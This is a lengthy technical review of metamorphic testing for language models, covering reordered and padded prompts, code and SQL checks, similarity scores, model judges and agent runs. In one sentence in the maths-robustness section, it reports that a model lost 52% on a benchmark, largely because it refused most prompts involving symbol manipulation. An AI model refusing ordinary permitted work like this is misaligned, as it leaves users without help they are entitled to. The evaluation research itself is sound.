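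Reordering can also reveal a shortcut. In an earlier version of the test, each prompt began with a list of the people's names, which happened to be in the same order as the queue. Qwen3.5-27B scored 90.5% on these prompts and 77.3% after the researchers shuffled the names. A smaller model they had trained on the unshuffled lists fell from 100% to 62.3%. It had been taking the answer from the list, which was not apparent from its score before the names were shuffled.

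### Adding another constraint

An added clause can be a further instruction, like the added constraints in IFEval++. The user then wants something new, so the reply should change, but every earlier constraint still applies. Vasileva found that models become less likely to meet each constraint as the number grows. The average pass rate for a single constraint, when there are k of them, is close to

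72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1).

With eight constraints, the models met each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 did much better than the rest, but its success rate for meeting every constraint fell below half at seven constraints.

An extra constraint that doesn't conflict with the user's other wishes can still make them harder to fulfil. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes constraints that help, hinder or don't affect others, and treats the influence as one-way. For example, a 50-word limit makes it harder to include ten keywords, but the keywords might have little effect on how hard the limit is to meet. Vasileva found only weak links between failures on different constraints, and attributes the collapse mainly to the build-up of separate small risks.

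Many of these failures don't look like misunderstandings. Vasileva also gave partial credit, so a 48-word reply to a request for 50 words scored about 0.96. That reply breaks the constraint but clearly reflects the requested length. With partial credit, Llama 3.1 405B averaged 74.6%, but it fully met only 46.4% of its constraints.

### Irrelevant details in maths problems

Researchers have mostly tested irrelevant additions on school mathematics, where the answers are numbers and easy to compare. Freda Shi and colleagues built GSM-IC, an early benchmark of this kind, in 2023. Chen and colleagues recount in their study of premise order that irrelevant context made models drastically less accurate. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced GSM-NoOp, which adds a clause that looks relevant but requires no operation. Qu and Gomes (2026) report in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem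 Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* that accuracy fell by up to 65%, and that Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

Later models still have some of this weakness. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added irrelevant details to school problems in Bangla and found that neither Gemini 2.5 Flash nor DeepSeek V3 was strongly robust to them. When Jiang and Zhai added sentences about unrelated people to their queues, 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right. Accuracy barely changed, and resending an unchanged prompt would have produced most of these changes.

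The strongest models of late 2026 have no well-known score on GSM-NoOp, and the nearest evidence is indirect. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) disguised competition problems in 13 ways, such as writing the text in a snaking pattern, but added no irrelevant facts. GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, largely because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Models that can recover a hard problem from scrambled text seem unlikely to make frequent mistakes when an easy one contains a superfluous clause. But this is a guess, because scrambled text doesn't test whether a model will use an irrelevant number.

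### Whether an added detail is harmless

Grice thought listeners assume that a speaker is trying to be relevant, and a listener who assumes this will look for a use for every detail. The expectation is especially strong in school mathematics, where most problems contain only the numbers needed to solve them. A model that uses an added number may therefore be reading the problem as its author would normally intend.

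How far this excuses the model depends on the clause. In a GSM8K problem that Qu and Gomes use as an example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. If a tester adds that two of the eggs are cracked, a reader might well assume that Janet can't sell them and answer $14. If the tester adds instead that two of the eggs are brown, subtracting them is hard to defend. If the added clause says that the neighbour's ducks lay 12 eggs, the model should leave those eggs out of the calculation.

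Qu and Gomes built their own version of GSM-NoOp because the original was never released. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each problem template, and a person chose one that left the answer unchanged but was plausible enough to distract. These two criteria conflict, because the most distracting clauses are the ones a reasonable person might think relevant. Qu and Gomes also wrote a neutral filler clause for each problem, with the same numbers and a similar length.

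Qu and Gomes then studied 346 problems that Llama 3.3 70B solved with the filler but not with the distracting clause. Extra length and stray digits can't explain these failures, so the clause's apparent relevance probably does. By changing the model's internal activations, they traced the errors to the layers where it selects which operations to perform. Strengthening 134 of its attention heads, the components that move information between words, corrected 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for a similar number of random heads outside those layers. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) similarly found that a small Qwen3 model paid more attention to the distracting text when it answered incorrectly.

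This evidence fits the objection and the charge of pattern matching equally well. A person who assumed the cracked eggs couldn't be sold would also choose the wrong operations. To tell a bad inference from a reasonable one, researchers would have to give people the same altered problems and count how many use the extra number.

Some additions are much more clearly irrelevant. *DAGGER* (2026) took maths problems in Bangla and added quantities that belonged to other people or places, and events that the text described as cancelled or hypothetical. Reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points and standard ones up to 41. Even a reader who expects every detail to matter has no reason to count a purchase that the problem says never took place. These drops are therefore better evidence of a fault than those on GSM-NoOp, although Bangla may have made the task harder for some models.

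Outside the classroom, there is also less reason to expect every detail in a request to be relevant. People explain why they are asking, mention how their day is going and paste in more than they need, expecting an assistant to pick out what matters. But a detail that doesn't change the task can still properly affect the reply. If the user who wants an email about Friday's meeting adds "Priya is on leave this week", the email might say that someone will send Priya the notes. A test that required the two emails to be equivalent would count this as a violation. It is safer to check that the second email still gives the right day and is short and friendly, and to let people who haven't seen the original request judge whether mentioning Priya is reasonable.

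## Deciding whether two outputs serve the same intent

Whether the email that mentions Priya counts as a violation depends on how the tester compares outputs. There are five main methods, listed here roughly from strict to loose:

| Method | What goes in | How it decides | Typical false alarm | Typical missed fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical labels | Two labels or numbers | They must be equal | "4" and "four" count as different | Both labels are wrong in the same way |
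| A checker on each output | One output at a time and a stated requirement | Both must pass | The checker is stricter than the user | Nobody wrote the requirement down |
| Execution | Two programs or database queries | They must give the same results on the same data | The rows are in a different order, which the user doesn't mind | They differ only on data nobody tried |
| Embedding similarity | Two texts, converted to lists of numbers | The similarity must exceed a threshold | The same content in very different words | "Thursday" instead of "Friday" |
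| A language model as judge | The request and both outputs | The model gives a verdict | The verdict depends on which output comes first | Both outputs sound right, and the judge overlooks an error |

Labels are the easiest outputs to compare. *LGMT* (2026), for example, asks models whether a conclusion follows from some premises, then rewrites the problem using rules of logic that can't change the answer. An audit of a sample of the reported violations suggested that few were false. Most requests can't be answered with a label, but a tester can still compare programs and database queries precisely by running them.

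### Running generated programs

Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, used this to find faulty code without knowing the right answers. They took the 164 prompts in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks. For each one, the method works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes a program from the original prompt.
2. GPT-4 paraphrases the task description, but not the function's name, inputs or examples, and writes another program from each paraphrase.
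3. A testing tool generates 20 inputs for the original program.
4. Every program runs on these inputs. If more than half of the paraphrase programs differ from the original program on at least one input, the method flags the original as faulty.

GPT-4 got 24 of the 164 programs wrong, according to HumanEval's own tests. Wang and Zhu used those tests only to score the method:

| Version of the method | Wrong programs caught (of 24) | False alarms (of 140 correct programs) |
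|---|---|---|
| Three paraphrases | 14 | 9 |
| Five paraphrases | 18 | 12 |
| Seven paraphrases | 18 | 16 |
| Same prompt five times, no paraphrasing | 13 or 14 | 10 |
| Five paraphrases, flag any difference | 18 or 20 | 31 |

Two rows give alternative numbers because the paper's percentages for them are slightly inconsistent. If the lower number in the last row is right, the stricter rule added 19 false alarms and caught nothing new.

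With five paraphrases, a developer would have to check 30 flagged programs to find 18 faulty ones. Of the 134 unflagged programs, 128 (95.5%) were correct, compared with 85.4% of all programs before any checking. That's useful, but paraphrasing caught only four or five more faults than the control run in the fourth row, so much of the method's power comes from GPT-4 writing different programs for the same prompt.

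The same researchers tested GPT-4o in a follow-up presented in April 2026 at ICSE, a software engineering conference. The method caught 70.6% of the wrong programs and wrongly flagged 6.1% of the correct ones. Given the benchmark's size, that is probably 12 of 17 wrong programs and 9 false alarms, so the small difference from GPT-4 doesn't mean much.

The method missed an error on a prompt to count the *n*-digit numbers that start or end with 1. GPT-4's paraphrases were nearly identical to the original prompt, and all the programs made the same mistake, so the method detected no disagreement.

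A false alarm came from a prompt to "remove all elements that occur more than once" from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a correct program returns 1, 3, 4. One paraphrase was worded "eliminate any repeating integers", which most programmers would probably read as keeping one copy of each number, giving 1, 2, 3, 4. Wang and Zhu blame the similarity of the paraphrases to each other, since one misleading wording repeated five times wins the vote. The more basic problem is that the paraphrases described a different task, so running the programs detected a real difference that the tester had introduced.

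### Comparing the results of database queries

Database queries raise the same problem in a form closer to user intent, because the person asking often can't read SQL and so can't notice a mistake. *Validating LLM-Generated SQL Queries through Metamorphic Prompting* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,968 incorrect queries written by two models. About 78% of them ran without an error message but didn't do what the user had asked. The most common mistake was joining tables incorrectly.

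Their tool, MRSQLGen, compares the results of queries written for several versions of a question. Some rewrites keep the question the same, so the results should be equal. Others narrow or widen it, so one result should contain the other. In one of their examples, a user asks: "List all customer names who placed orders in 2024, ordered by name." Suppose the database contains four orders:

| Customer | Order date |
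|---|---|
| Alice | 2024-01-15 |
| Bob | 2024-05-03 |
| Charlie | 2024-05-10 |
| Diana | 2024-08-01 |

The model writes a query with the condition `order_date = '2024'`. No date is equal to the text "2024", so the query returns nothing, and the user may conclude that nobody ordered anything that year. MRSQLGen then tries other versions:

| Question | Condition in the new query | Result | Expected relation | Does it hold? |
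|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders in May 2024 | From 2024-05-01 to 2024-05-31 | Bob, Charlie | The original result contains these names | No |
| Orders from 2023 to 2024 | From 2023-01-01 to 2024-12-31 | All four names | These names contain the original result | Yes |
| Orders in 2024, with an instruction to think step by step | From 2024-01-01 to 2024-12-31 | All four names | The results are equal | No |

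The second relation holds only because every list contains the empty list, so it could not have exposed this fault. MRSQLGen flags a query when more than 80% of the relations fail. Only two of the three failed here, so MRSQLGen would need further rewrites to catch the fault.

Suppose the model makes the same mistake every time. For May it writes `order_date = '2024-05'`, for the longer period it looks for dates equal to "2023" or "2024", and for the third version it repeats the original condition. All four queries return nothing. Empty results are equal and contain each other, so every relation holds and the tests don't detect the fault.

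Two queries can also return the same results by luck. Even the corrected query lists a customer once per order, so someone who had ordered twice would appear twice. A query that removes duplicates returns the same four names from this database because each customer has ordered only once. No program can decide for every pair of SQL queries whether they would return the same results on every possible database, so a tester can only try more data, preferably with awkward cases such as repeat customers. Lucky matches may not matter much on standard benchmarks, though. Lin and colleagues read 100 queries that returned the right result but were written differently from the reference query, and 98 were correct.

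They tested MRSQLGen on questions from two benchmarks, Spider and the harder Bird, using five models. These are the results for GPT-4o. "Caught" is the share of wrong queries that a method flagged, and "correct flags" is the share of flagged queries that really were wrong:

| Method | Spider, caught | Spider, correct flags | Bird, caught | Bird, correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRSQLGen | 56.0% | 78.2% | 69.2% | 69.6% |
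| MRSQLGen with ten ordinary paraphrases | 45.4% | 80.0% | 54.0% | 60.0% |
| MRSQLGen, flagging any violation | 57.2% | 72.6% | 87.2% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5.1 as judge | 36.9% | 71.6% | 45.4% | 60.4% |
| SelfCheckGPT (same question, repeated) | 8.3% | 20.0% | 12.4% | 66.6% |

MRSQLGen normally chooses its rewrites from 26 rules, based on the mistakes that models made on similar questions. For example, it narrows or widens the range in a question about a date range. Replacing these rewrites with ordinary paraphrases lowered the share of errors caught by 11 percentage points on Spider and 15 on Bird. This is good evidence that rewrites should target likely misunderstandings.

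The comparison with SelfCheckGPT is less fair than it looks, because SelfCheckGPT compared the text of the repeated queries, not their results. The table therefore doesn't show how well resubmitting the question would work if the tester ran the queries. Wang and Zhu's control run suggests it might work much better. GPT-5.1 was also at a disadvantage, because it had to judge each query without seeing what the query returned.

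MRSQLGen's performance also varied a lot between models. It caught 98.6% of CodeLlama's wrong queries on Bird, and 90.5% of its flags were correct. For DeepSeek-Coder on Spider, fewer than half of its flags were correct. The tool itself caused many of the errors. It missed faults when it picked a rule that didn't fit the mistake, and it raised false alarms when the model introduced a new mistake into a rewritten query. *Hallucination Detection for LLM-based Text-to-SQL Generation via Two-Stage Metamorphic Testing* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) pursues the same goal with a different metamorphic method.

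### Similarity scores

Emails can't be compared by running them, but one automatic alternative is to convert both texts into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The tester measures how similar the lists are, usually on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction, and sets a threshold. Terragni, whose tool LLMorph uses a score of this kind, acknowledges that the score effectively becomes part of the oracle.

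Two outputs can have similar content without being equally useful. "The meeting has moved to Friday" and "The meeting has moved to Thursday" are about the same thing and share almost every word, but only one of them is right. A cheerful three-line email and a formal one might share few words and both be fine. With a higher similarity threshold, a test would wrongly accept fewer pairs like the first but wrongly reject more like the second, and a lower threshold would do the opposite.

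De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, relied on embeddings in a study of seven open models. They gave each model 19 problems from subjects such as physics, economics and biology, in eight versions: unchanged, paraphrased, with the facts reordered, longer, shorter, in an academic setting, in a business setting, and with an added contrast to another scenario. They compared each solution with a written reference solution and calculated

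Δ = similarity(solution to the new version, reference) − similarity(solution to the original, reference).

They counted a response as stable if Δ was between −0.05 and 0.05:

| Model | Average similarity to the reference | Average size of Δ | Stable responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.514 | 0.049 | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.529 | 0.072 | 69.7% |
| Hermes 4 405B | 0.618 | 0.109 | 67.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.470 | 0.107 | 67.1% |
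| gpt-oss-120b | 0.441 | 0.143 | 64.5% |
| Hermes 4 70B | 0.667 | 0.086 | 50.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.445 | 0.211 | 27.0% |

De Zarzà and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to be less stable. Only the results for the two Qwen models clearly support this. The larger Hermes model has a higher average change but more stable responses, and the difference between the two Hermes models isn't statistically significant. The larger gpt-oss model is more stable than the smaller one on both measures, although they describe it in the text as less stable on several metrics.

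The measure itself is a bigger problem. Two solutions can be equally similar to the reference and still contradict each other. If one gives a ball's landing time as 12 seconds and the other gives 21, Δ may be close to zero, and the study did not check the final answer separately. A correct solution that uses another method could move Δ past 0.05. The measure also needs a reference solution for every problem, whereas the main advantage of metamorphic testing is that it doesn't need one.

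Other choices in the set-up probably added noise. Each model answered each version once, with random sampling. Replies stopped at 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, before they reached an answer. All seven models did worse on the version with an added contrast, but the researchers say this change doesn't strictly preserve meaning. The stability rates therefore show how much the text of the solutions varied, but are weak evidence of whether rewording made a model solve a different problem or get a different answer.

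Checking whether each text implies, or *entails*, the other, as Faghih and colleagues did with paraphrases, is more sensitive to a changed fact. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) also screens reworded inputs this way, but its formula could compare two outputs, y₁ and y₂:

score = min(P(y₁ entails y₂), P(y₂ entails y₁)).

Taking the lower probability detects when only one email mentions a room number. But if the user never asked for a room number, this is a false alarm, because the test measures whether two texts give the same information, without any input about what the user wanted.

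### Language models as judges

To take the request into account, the tester can give a language model judge the request and both outputs, and ask whether the outputs do the same job. In principle, the judge could recognise that mentioning Priya is harmless but giving the wrong day is not. But because the judge is a language model responding to a prompt, it may have the weakness the test is meant to detect.

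The order in which a judge model sees the two outputs is one source of error. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked judges which of two answers was better, then swapped the answers and asked again. A consistent judge should prefer the same answer both times. In the harder half of the study, all the answers to a question came from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, much as both outputs in a metamorphic test come from the model being tested. The best judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of these cases. Having the judge write down its criteria first reduced the inconsistency by 16%.

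People aren't a perfect standard either. In the same study, human judges were inconsistent on about a third of pairs in complex tasks.

Model judges can also give different verdicts on the same pair of responses. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts disagreed with the majority. The order of the responses was randomised between trials, which may explain some of the disagreement. Switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases, although that test used only ten questions. The models were old, and the responses were deliberately close in quality, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges scored them separately.

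The judges often picked a winner between two responses they rated almost equally, so a tester who asks "Which is better?" in metamorphic testing will find differences that don't matter. It's better to ask whether each output does what the user wanted.

*JudgeSense* provides the broadest evidence on wording. It covers 25 judges and 880 items, each with two versions of the judging instructions. Every judge answered each version twice, so the researchers could subtract the disagreement that occurs without any rewording:

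| What the judge had to do | Agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Say whether a statement is correct | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

Newer models still have the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same coherence rating 91.6% of the time when the instructions stayed the same and 73.6% when they changed. For the yes-or-no question about correctness, its agreement fell only from 99.0% to 96.0%. A judge in a metamorphic test should therefore give a yes-or-no verdict rather than a score out of five. The comparison depends on the paired instructions asking for the same judgement, which neither people nor an independent model checked for the current version of the benchmark.

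Even the layout of a judge's instructions can affect its judgments. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) moved the exceptions in a safety policy to the front without changing their content, and up to 9.1% of verdicts changed beyond the normal variation. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores shift when the scoring criteria appear in another order.

None of these studies tested judges on whether two outputs serve the same request, so a tester can't assume the same error rates apply. But the tester can check the judge before using it. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) rewrites responses in ways that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as changing the layout, and in ways that should reverse it. The rewrites that should reverse the verdict catch a judge that always returns "equivalent".

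The right relation depends on what the judge is assessing. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) point out in *SANE* that adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision but raise one for coverage. Their tool uses Claude Opus 5 to read a judge's instructions and design tests for that judge. Of the 77 groups of tests that passed validation, 31 exposed at least one violation, and all five judges tested had violations. For faithfulness to a source, the tests ranked 11 models in a similar order to a benchmark with human labels (rank correlation 0.85).

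Because one violation was enough to count against a group and each judge scored each input only once, chance may explain some of the 31. A language model, GPT-5.2, decided which tests of the judges were valid, so at some point a person has to check a sample of its decisions.

A tester can run the judge in both orders and accept a verdict only if it stays the same. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) applies this rule when scoring judges, counting one as correct only if it is right in both orders. A person can then review the pairs on which the verdict changed. Repeating the question also helps, but it can't correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time. Yagubyan found that it took 11 trials on average for a majority vote to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50, which multiplies the number of judge calls in a large test.

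### Comparing what agents do

An agent takes actions, such as searching a calendar or sending an email, by calling software tools. The tester can compare the state the agent leaves behind, the tool calls it made, or the reasoning it wrote. De Zarzà and colleagues describe their models as agents, but each one only wrote a solution to a textbook problem, so their study isn't evidence about how agents act. INTENTEST, which uses reworded tasks, does test agents that call tools.

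Suppose a user asks an agent to "book a room for Friday's meeting, then email the team the room number". Five runs might go like this:

| Run | What the agent does | Same final state as run A? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Books room 12, emails "room 12" | – | Yes |
| B | Looks up the team's addresses, lists the free rooms, books room 12, emails "room 12" | Yes | Yes |
| C | Books room 14, emails "room 14" | No | Yes, if room 14 is suitable |
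| D | Emails "room 12", then books room 12 | Yes | Risky: someone else could have taken the room first |
| E | Books rooms 12 and 14, emails "room 12", cancels room 14 | Yes | Perhaps not: it briefly blocked a room that others might have wanted |

Requiring identical tool calls would reject run B, whose extra steps only looked things up. This is too strict for most requests because one agent may check the calendar before booking, while another may try to book and deal with a refusal. The tester can loosen the rule by ignoring calls that only read information and by enforcing an order only where the task needs one, as it does here, where the booking has to come before the email.

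Comparing final states accepts run B but wrongly rejects run C. It also accepts runs D and E, because the final state doesn't show the risk in one or the extra booking in the other. A better method is to use a checker that requires one suitable room booked for Friday and one email to the team with that room's number. This checker accepts run C. To catch the problems in runs D and E, the tester also needs to check the actions themselves. This second check is essential if the user has restricted how the agent may work, for instance by saying "ask me before you book anything", because an agent that never asked could still produce the final state the user wanted.

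Both runs must also start from the same state. If the agent books room 12 in the first run and nobody cancels the booking, it can't book that room in the second. The tester would then blame the new wording for a difference that the first run caused.

Written reasoning is the weakest basis for comparison, because agents can make the same booking after different reasoning or act differently after the same reasoning. De Zarzà and colleagues measured how similar the reasoning was across versions of a problem, but they also cite a 2023 finding by Tamera Lanham and colleagues that the steps a model writes down often don't determine its answer. The reasoning can still help a tester work out why two runs diverged. If an agent booked Thursday after one wording and wrote that it took "Friday's meeting" to mean the meeting's old date, the tester knows which words to look at.

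## What a violation shows: random variation, false alarms and missed faults

Suppose an agent books a room for Friday after one wording of a request and for Thursday after another. It may have misread the second wording, but it might have booked different days even if the user had sent the same request twice, or the tester's rewording may have changed which day the user seems to want. And if the agent wrongly books Thursday both times, comparing the two bookings won't reveal the mistake. The LLMorph study by Cho and colleagues provides figures on all these possibilities.

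### The LLMorph study

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that state metamorphic relations for language software, and extracted 191 relations covering 24 tasks. They implemented 36 of these in LLMorph and ran them on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, scoring sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text. For each task they drew 1,000 inputs from a labelled dataset. They tested a November 2023 version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all since superseded. The paper reports 561,267 tests in total, but its tables add up to 549,548.

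The average violation rate was 18%, with GPT-4 lowest at 14% and Hermes 2 highest at 21%. Rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. One relation near 0% chains two inferences and requires only that the model's final answer is not "contradiction", so two of the three possible answers satisfy it. The relation with the 80% rate swaps two entities that have an asymmetrical relationship, such as a parent and a child, which should reverse the answer. Cho and colleagues list this relation among those that find many faults and raise few false alarms. A violation rate therefore depends on how demanding the relation is as well as how good the model is, and the 18% average would change if the researchers had picked a different 36 relations.

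Whether a pair of outputs counts as a violation also depends on how they are compared. LLMorph compares inference labels directly, but for free text it uses an embedding similarity score. It treats two answers as equivalent at 0.8 or more and as different at 0.4 or less, so a pair that scores 0.6 violates both relations that require equivalent answers and relations that require different ones. For numbers such as sentiment scores, *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives a tolerance of 0.1.

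The researchers started with a single threshold of 0.6. They then read pairs of outputs from a preliminary run and chose thresholds that kept 75% of the real faults. They accepted losing the other quarter to reduce false alarms.

### False alarms

To find out how many violations were real faults, Cho and colleagues randomly selected three for each combination of model, task and relation, and three of the authors read them. The paper says in one place that they read 967 violations and in another that they read 937, the number that their later publications repeat. The sampling plan allows at most 972, so 967 seems more likely. They judged 62% to be real faults and attributed the other 38% to several causes:

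| Cause of the false alarm | Example |
|---|---|
| The transformation changed the input too much | "What is the capital of Chile?" became "What is the apitpul of Chile?" |
| The comparison failed to recognise that two answers agree | "Unknown" and another reply meaning that the passage doesn't give the answer |
| The answers differ but are both right | Charles II as the "son" and as the "successor" of Charles I |
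| The relation makes no sense for this input | One case, after a change of tense |
| Other | An empty reply |

Faulty transformations were the most common cause of false alarms. Some changed the input too little, which matters when the relation requires a different answer. The researchers used Hermes 2 to write the more complicated follow-up inputs, and they tried the model out informally but did not validate it.

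Replies meaning "unknown" caused 31% of the false alarms in question answering, and multiple correct answers caused 24% of those in relation extraction. The inference task had no comparison errors because each output is one of three labels. According to the tool paper by Cho and colleagues, the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task, so the average of 38% is little help to a tester deciding whether to trust a particular relation. The average also gives a relation with a handful of violations the same weight as one with thousands, so the rate across all violations may be different.

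Cho and colleagues' false-alarm rate is higher than most in earlier work on language software, although they consider it comparable. Of the 15 earlier studies they list, 13 reported no rate above 38% in any experiment. The higher rate may come from applying relations to tasks they weren't designed for. For example, replacing "tallest" with "highest" is harmless in a question about buildings, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review can legitimately raise its sentiment score.

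The paper also says that metamorphic testing finds faults "at zero human cost". Generating the tests may take no human labour, but the study produced 99,099 violations. If 38% of them were false alarms, a developer acting on the results would have to weed out about 38,000. Cho and colleagues suggest ranking violations by the relation that produced them and by how far apart the outputs are, so that people read the most promising first.

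A real fault can also be hard to trace. When a conventional program fails a test, a programmer can usually find the line of code responsible. Terragni points out that the cause of a language model's failure may lie in billions of parameters and in training data the tester has never seen.

### Missed faults

Because the four datasets have labels, Cho and colleagues could also check whether the model's answer to each source input was right. These are the averages over all tests, which add up to 101% because of rounding:

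| | Relation holds | Relation violated |
|---|---|---|
| Source answer right | 53% | 11% |
| Source answer wrong | 27% | 10% |

The source answer was wrong in about 37% of tests, and in 27% the relation held anyway. The share of wrong source answers that went unflagged is therefore

27 / (27 + 10) ≈ 73%.

A violation only modestly raises the chance that the source answer is wrong, from 37% before the comparison to 10/21, or about 48%.

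The test misses many wrong answers because the model often repeats them on the follow-up input. About 63% of the model's answers are right, so if its source and follow-up answers were independent, a wrong source answer would differ from the follow-up answer at least 63% of the time. They actually differed about 27% of the time, because a model that misunderstands a passage tends to misunderstand the paraphrase too.

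The missed share varies between tasks and models. These percentages come from rounded figures, so they are approximate:

| | Source answers marked wrong | Share of those that went unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 24% | 88% |
| Inference | 29% | 79% |
| Sentiment | 18% | 72% |
| Relation extraction | 87% | 66% |
| GPT-4, all tasks | 26% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, all tasks | 36% | 78% |
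| Hermes 2, all tasks | 36% | 72% |

GPT-4 made the fewest errors, but the tests missed a larger share of them. This complicates Terragni's advice to rerun the same relations whenever a model or prompt changes and watch for shifts in the violation rate. A rise is a good reason to investigate, but a fall is harder to interpret because the new model may be right more often or may repeat its mistakes more consistently.

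The 73% figure covers one relation at a time, although LLMorph applied many relations to the same inputs. Adding a misspelling may expose a fault that a paraphrase misses, so a whole suite of relations would miss fewer wrong answers but raise more false alarms. On the other hand, the calculation counts every violation on a wrong source answer as a detected fault, even if a garbled follow-up input caused the violation.

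The labels aren't always reliable. The 87% error rate in relation extraction is mostly due to scoring that accepted only one answer when several were right. If the label for David Bowie and "Space Oddity" is "singer" and the model answers "author" both times, the table lists a missed fault even though "author" is also correct.

The calculation also leaves out wrong follow-up answers. In 11% of tests the source answer was right but the relation failed, and Cho and colleagues present these as faults that ordinary testing with labels misses. Some must be false alarms. If 62% were real faults, as in the manual check, real faults would make up about 7% of tests. Ordinary testing misses them only because the researchers applied each label only to the source input. If a paraphrase has the same answer as the original, the original's label is also right for the paraphrase. A tester who has labels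 can therefore score both answers against them, which also catches pairs that are wrong in the same way, so metamorphic testing is useful mainly when there are no labels.

*Effectiveness of symmetric metamorphic relations* makes the same kind of check on ten language models and two public datasets, using labels to separate correct consistent predictions from wrong ones. Five of the ten models never violated a relation that changed the letter case of the prompt, so that relation could not expose any of their wrong predictions.

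### Disagreement by chance

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and on each run the model gives the right one with probability *p*. Two runs on the same question disagree if the first is right and the second wrong, which has probability p(1 − p), or the other way round, which is equally likely. The chance of disagreement is therefore

2p(1 − p).

A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time would violate an invariance relation on that question in 18% of tests even if the tester changed nothing. The violation rate would be about 2% for a model that is correct 99% of the time, and 50% for one that is correct half the time.

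A tester can't work out the chance rate from a model's overall accuracy and has to measure it with control runs. One model might have a 90% chance of success on every question. Another might always succeed on 90% of the questions and always fail on the rest, so its result on a given question never changes between runs. Both have an accuracy of 90%, but their chance rates are 18% and 0%.

LLMorph includes such a control, although Cho and colleagues don't treat it as one. Relation 49 in their catalogue is "no transformation": the input stays the same and the outputs should be equivalent. It comes from research on fake-news detection. Paraphrasing is relation 51. Their violation rates, with some others for comparison, were:

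| Change to the input | Number in the catalogue | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 10% |
| Capitalisation | 102 | 10% |
| Singular to plural or the reverse | 149 | 10% |
| Tense | 155 | 10% |
| Added spaces | 5 | 12% |
| Paraphrase | 51 | 17% |
| Synonyms | 8 | 19% |

More than half of the paraphrase violations appear likely to have occurred without any paraphrasing, and changing the tense appears to have caused no more violations than repeating the question. The control's 10% violation rate includes comparison errors, such as treating two differently worded versions of "unknown" as different answers. Including these errors in the control is useful because they also affect the paraphrase tests.

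The two rates aren't quite comparable because they come from different mixes of tasks. In question answering and inference, LLMorph paraphrased each of the two parts of the input separately and then both together, which tripled the number of paraphrase tests for those tasks. Judging by the number of tests, sentiment and relation extraction make up about 46% of the control runs but only 22% of the paraphrase tests. Those two tasks had the highest violation rates, so the control rate is probably too high for this comparison, and the gap between 10% and 17% would probably be wider with the same mix of tasks. The changes of capitalisation and tense might also have a small effect.

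Chance also makes individual examples hard to interpret. In the tool paper, Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o a passage stating that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and asked which geological features glaciers form. The prompt told the model to use only the passage and to write "unknown" if it couldn't answer. GPT-4o answered "unknown" at first and "cirque" after LLMorph added some spaces. Glaciers do carve cirques, contrary to a footnote in the paper, but the passage doesn't contain that fact, so "unknown" was the right answer and "cirque" broke the user's instruction. But one pair of runs can't show that the spaces caused the change, because GPT-4o might also have answered "cirque" if given the original prompt again.

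### Running the violations again

Cho and colleagues conclude that randomness is not a major concern. They base this on nine more runs of the source and follow-up inputs behind each of the 99,099 violations. Counting the first run, 62% of the input pairs violated the relation in at least six of the ten runs, including 28% that did so in all ten. Another 8% violated it only in the first run.

Averaged over all the pairs, a violation recurred in about 61% of the re-runs. This is far more often than an arbitrary test fails, so some pairs reliably produce violations. But a tester who re-runs a pair after seeing a violation has about a 39% chance of not seeing it again.

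The researchers did not re-run the tests that had passed, so they measured only half of the instability. The overall violation rate should be about the same in a second run, since the tests haven't changed. If 39% of the violations disappear in that run (about 7% of all tests), roughly as many tests that passed the first time must now fail. Zheng and colleagues note more generally in their survey that a relation can seem to hold in a few runs and then fail in repeated trials.

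A violation that recurs may not be due to the new wording. If a relation-extraction question has four acceptable answers and the model picks among them at random, two runs on the same input differ 75% of the time. Most such pairs would fail in at least six of ten runs even if the input never changed. With only two possible answers, two runs on the same input disagree at most half the time, so chance can't explain a pair that fails every time.

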